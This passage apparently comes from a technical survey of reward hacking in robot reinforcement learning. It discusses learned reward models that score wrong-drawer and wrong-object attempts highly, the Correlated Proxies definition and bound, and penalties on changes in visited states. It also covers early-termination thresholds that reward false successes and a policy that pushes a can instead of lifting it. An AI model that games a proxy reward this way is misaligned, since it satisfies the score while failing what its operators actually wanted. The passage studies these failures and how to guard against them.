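The frozen policy could do the task, but the selector trained on Robometer mostly chose sequences that opened the wrong drawer. Success fell because those sequences scored highest, as in the reversed version of the worked example. The frozen policy had been trained on learned rewards earlier, which may have made the problem worse. Even so, freezing a policy does not prevent reward hacking if its behaviour already includes a mistake that scores well.

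### Penalizing changes in the states visited

*Correlated Proxies* defines a policy as hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a reference policy. The pretrained policy is a natural reference here. The proxy's quality is its positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while cars drive normally, but optimising it led automated cars to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster.

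Whether the drawer result fits this definition depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If the true reward counts only successes, fine-tuning on Robometer improved the policy. If the true reward also subtracts more than about 94% of the value of a success for each wrong-object failure, the 10.9-point increase in those failures outweighs the 10.2-point gain in successes, and the policy was reward hacking. The result fits the definition from Skalse and colleagues even if only success counts, because policies trained on Robometer earned higher Robometer scores than those trained on true completion but succeeded less often.

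The paper also proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there. With an r of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1 instead, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement.

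KL penalties usually compare the actions two policies would choose in the same state. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing the states they visit instead, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a fine-tuned arm moves its hand 0.2 mm further left at each step, and its normal random variation is 1 mm per step. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.02, but after 300 uncorrected steps the hand is 60 mm further left. Random variation alone would typically move it about 17 mm. The paper's own example is a simulated insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin each time, until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

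The researchers estimated the change in visited states with a discriminator, much like the one in an adversarial motion prior, and subtracted a penalty from the reward. The table shows true rewards in three simulations. Values closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
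| Best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on states visited | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalizing changes in visited states did better in all three tests. But the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which an engineer without one could not do. None of the tests involved a robot arm.

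This kind of penalty might not have helped much in the drawer task, because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. Based only on the shares of the three outcomes, χ² is about 0.21 for the policies trained on Robometer and 0.15 for those trained on true completion, so a penalty would discourage the good change nearly as much as the bad one. Luo and colleagues also found that the two groups' actions had moved about equally far from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. Gentler training on Robometer slowed the rise in wrong-object failures but didn't stop it.

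### False successes on a real arm

A reward model can do more harm if it also decides when an attempt is over. Liang and colleagues used RoboReward and Robometer in this way to improve a pretrained VLA on a real arm, keeping the VLA frozen and learning which noise to give it. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, over 20 test trials each. On a two-stage task, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but reached 70% with Robometer.

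RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had done something other than the assigned task, such as picking up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early, and training reinforced the mistake. As with the simulated hand that blocked the judges' view, this could happen without the policy having learned how its attempts were scored.

With Robometer, the policy learned to avoid moving the wrong object, the opposite of what happened with the drawers. How similar the objects looked may partly explain the difference. In the stacking task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.52 to 0.67 for stacks of the near-red decoy, depending on position, but only 0.12 to 0.17 for stacks of the blue decoy. A reward model that works on one table may therefore fail when someone adds a similar object.

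Luo and colleagues also tested the training recipe that Liang and colleagues had published with Robometer. The reward at each step is the predicted progress minus 1, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In attempts with the frozen diffusion policy, the estimate passed this threshold in 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. It also did so about 60 steps earlier on average in the failures, so the robot avoided some of the step penalties. When the team fine-tuned the drawer policy with this recipe, the success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 11.1.

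### Pushing instead of grasping

A policy can also find an unexpected way to earn a sparse reward even when the success signal is correct. In a simulated task used by Li and colleagues, a robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After fine-tuning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in a task of placing one object beside another.

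Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut" and present it as a useful discovery. The can ends up where the instruction requires, and pushing avoids the difficult grasp. A successful push and a successful grasp earn the same reward, so by the KL formula pushing becomes more likely relative to grasping only if it succeeds more often. The demonstrations contained no deliberate pushes, but failed grasps may have shoved the can into place often enough for training to reinforce pushing.

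However, the people who gave the demonstrations may have lifted the can for reasons that the reward doesn't include. Pushing an open can might spill it, and on a crowded table it could knock something else over. Pushing is therefore a good solution if the owner cares only about the can's final position, but a hack if the owner wanted it lifted.

The team also ran fine-tuned policies on real arms. Average success over four tasks rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, but those tasks did not include moving the can. The evidence for pushing therefore comes from simulation, which may model friction and tipping poorly. An engineer who wants the can lifted could count an attempt as successful only if the can first rises a few centimetres, much as Popov and colleagues required for their brick.
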